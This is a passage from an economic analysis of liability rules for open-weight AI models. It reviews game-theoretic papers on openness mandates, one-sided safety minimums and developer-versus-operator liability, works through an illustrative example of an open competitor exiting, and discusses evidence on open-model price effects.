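
Qiu and colleagues also find that developers generally prefer to stay closed when their models perform well. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reaches a similar result using a different economic model. Liability for open release would therefore change little for the leading developers, most of which would stay closed anyway. It would fall mainly on developers that release their weights because they are behind, and their free models may be what holds down the leaders' prices.

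### An incumbent that helps its own competitor

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a competing developer. An incumbent chooses its fee and how much technical information, tooling and access to make public. A customer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the incumbent's model for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers another model, and the customer can switch to it.

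Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's model easier to adopt. The experience the customer gains with the incumbent's model is a reason to stay, and the incumbent's best strategy depends on how valuable that experience is.

| Value of experience | Strategy | Fee | Openness | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
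| Low | Harvest | High | Full | Switches |
| Medium | Defend | High | Restricted | Stays |
| High | Dominate | Low | Partial, but greater than in Defend | Stays |

A law requiring full openness can reduce adaptation if the incumbent would otherwise have chosen the Dominate strategy. Under the law, the incumbent can no longer keep the customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee, and the higher fee can discourage adaptation more than the extra openness encourages it. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when it leaves society worse off overall. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with the entrant's model. A subsidy for using AI can also backfire, because the incumbent may respond by restricting openness and raising its fee by more than the subsidy.

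Liability that made openness costly would tend to have the opposite effect from the mandate. An incumbent that would have chosen full openness might restrict it, making the entrant's model harder for the customer to adopt. The entrant could then lose business even if it faced no liability itself. An incumbent that was already restricting openness to keep its customer would give up little.

### Safety rules for only one company

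Legislators who want to protect open developers may prefer to regulate the companies that build products on their models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can make the products less safe. In their simplest economic model, a developer chooses how much safety to build into a general-purpose AI model. An application company then adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

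The table applies their example to companies that split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Added by developer | Added by application company | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, application company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for developer, 1.00 for application company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

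When only the application company must meet a minimum safety level, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the application company will do the work. A minimum of 0.38 would do more damage, cutting final safety to 0.38. Minimums for both companies can make the product safer and raise both profits, because each company can rely on the other to do its part.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while placing no duty on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He adds that policymakers can't use the model to choose between liability, audits and taxes.

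Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A publisher of free weights that receives no share of an application company's revenue would add no safety in this model even without the minimum, so it would have no safety effort to withdraw. The result applies better to a closed developer that sells access, or to a publisher whose cloud income depends on the safety of its customers' products. If the European exemption for non-commercial open-source software covered such a publisher, it would be worrying, because only the application company would be liable.

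### Should the developer or the operator pay?

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) does include liability for harm. In its model, an operator such as an engineer uses AI to decide whether to go ahead with a risky project. The AI sometimes gives false but plausible advice, and a mistake can harm third parties. The developer can invest in making the AI more reliable, and the operator can spend resources checking its advice.

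If the operator is liable, it makes the right decisions about the project and about checking the AI's advice. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because customers can't see the investment and so won't pay for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the operator may check too little. An operator with a reputation to protect may also become too cautious and avoid the AI altogether, because it expects not to check the advice.

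De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a project worth 4 that has a 30% chance of a hidden danger. The danger would cost strangers 20 and the operator 4 in lost reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable advice. The table gives the expected total gain on these figures, net of any investment cost.

| Chance that the AI is reliable before investment | Operator liable | Developer liable |
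|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

Operator liability works better while the AI is unreliable because it makes the operator check for errors. Once the AI is more reliable, there are fewer errors to catch, and the developer's investment is worth more.

If customers could see how reliable the AI was, operator liability would lead both parties to make the best choices. Open weights make reliability easier to see, since anyone can test them. But developers would invest in reliability because customers would pay more for it, so a developer who releases weights for free would need some other reward.

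De Chiara and colleagues also discuss Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. Judging by their model, the promise attracts customers and gives Microsoft a reason to prevent infringement.

These four models assume that the operator makes honest mistakes, so their results have little bearing on criminals. They also assume that both parties can pay damages, and they leave competition between developers to later work. None of them therefore shows what happens when liability falls on an open developer that competes with a closed one.

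| Model | What the law does | Liability for harm? | Competing developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Penalises models that aren't open enough | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Requires openness or subsidises use | No | Yes |
| Laufer and colleagues | Sets minimum safety levels | No | No |
| De Chiara and colleagues | Makes the developer or operator pay damages | Yes | No |

### What if the open competitor leaves?

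The following example combines liability with competition. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a forecast.

Suppose people want to run 100 million tasks a year, and computing costs $1 a task. Businesses account for 60 million tasks, each worth $4 to them on a closed service and $3 on an open model that they must run themselves. The other 40 million tasks are worth $2 each on either. The open developer charges nothing for its model but gains $15 million a year in other ways from releasing it. Criminals misuse the open model, while the closed service blocks them and causes no harm.

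A business gains $2 a task by running the open model, so the closed developer can charge no more than $2. If the open developer leaves, the closed developer raises its price to $4. It could still sell to everyone at $2, but it would earn $100 million instead of the $180 million it earns at $4. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, apart from the price.

| | Open model available | Open model withdrawn |
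|---|---|---|
| Closed developer's price per task | $2 | $4 |
| Users' net gain | 160 | 0 |
| Closed developer's profit | 60 | 180 |
| Open developer's gain | 15 | 0 |
| Total before harm | 235 | 180 |
| Total if the open model causes harm of 30 | 205 | 180 |
| Total if it causes harm of 80 | 155 | 180 |

Under strict liability, the open developer leaves if it expects damages above $15 million. Society then loses $55 million: the developer's own $15 million gain and the $40 million that users gained from tasks nobody now runs. Its exit therefore benefits society only if it prevents more than $55 million of harm. If the harm is between $15 million and $55 million, liability removes a competitor that society would be better off keeping.

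The closed developer's profit rises by $120 million. This gain is a transfer from businesses, not a loss to society, but it gives the closed developer a strong reason to support the rule. The closed developer could gain even if the rule cost it money. If defending lawsuits cost each developer $20 million a year, the open developer would leave the market, and the closed developer's profit would rise from $60 million to $160 million. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A closed developer may also support liability because it sincerely fears the harm, so its support is weak evidence about whether the rule is good.

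A negligence rule could produce a better result than either outcome in the table. Suppose the open developer could halve the harm by spending $5 million on testing. It would do so and stay in the market, and society would gain $215 million in the low-harm case and $190 million in the high-harm case.

The loss from higher prices also depends on what other competitors exist. If a second closed service were just as good, competition would push the price down towards $1 with or without the open model. Withdrawal would then cost society only the open developer's $15 million, and strict liability would lead that developer to the right decision. A comparable foreign open model would keep the closed service's price at $2, but criminals could use that model too.

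### Do open models lower prices?

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure and found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. This price gap doesn't show how much closed developers would charge if open models disappeared.

Market concentration has fallen as open models have spread. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. Du had no sales data and had to estimate market shares. The paper also finds that prices began falling faster around May 2024. That month, DeepSeek offered an open model for $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI began charging $5 for performance that had cost $30.

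Du writes that each major open release triggers measurable price cuts by closed competitors, but the paper doesn't compare closed models' prices just before and after those releases. OpenAI may have planned its May price cut before it knew what DeepSeek would charge.

The pressure on prices seems weaker for the best models. Du estimates that prices of the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while prices of the most expensive class followed no steady trend. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. That spring, OpenAI still charged $10 for o3, its next leading reasoning model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that open models offered the best performance at low and mid-range prices, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates.

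This pattern fits a pricing model in *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics. When a cheap open model arrives, the users who value AI most stay with the closed developer's premium service, and those who value it least switch to the open model. The closed developer cuts its prices for the users in between, who might otherwise leave. If liability drove open models off the market, those middle users would probably face the largest price increases, while the users who value AI least might stop using it.

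Estimates of how much customers respond to prices vary widely. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Part of the gap may arise because *State of AI* compares different models, and more expensive models are often better.

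Taboga estimates that the share of OpenRouter's traffic handled by closed models from four leading American developers fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Open models took most of the growth in traffic, but the closed models' traffic still grew nearly fortyfold.

Judging by market prices, a new open model may hurt similar developers more than the closed leaders. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in two other Chinese developers of open models, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5% and those linked to Anthropic by 2%. Taboga thinks large American companies have some protection because they also sell tools, support and contractual guarantees. He warns that other news moved markets on the same days, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the release.

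If he is right, a lawsuit that drove out one open developer would mainly help its closest open competitors, and prices might hardly change. A rule that drove out most open developers would raise prices more, because closed developers would no longer have to compete with a cheap substitute.
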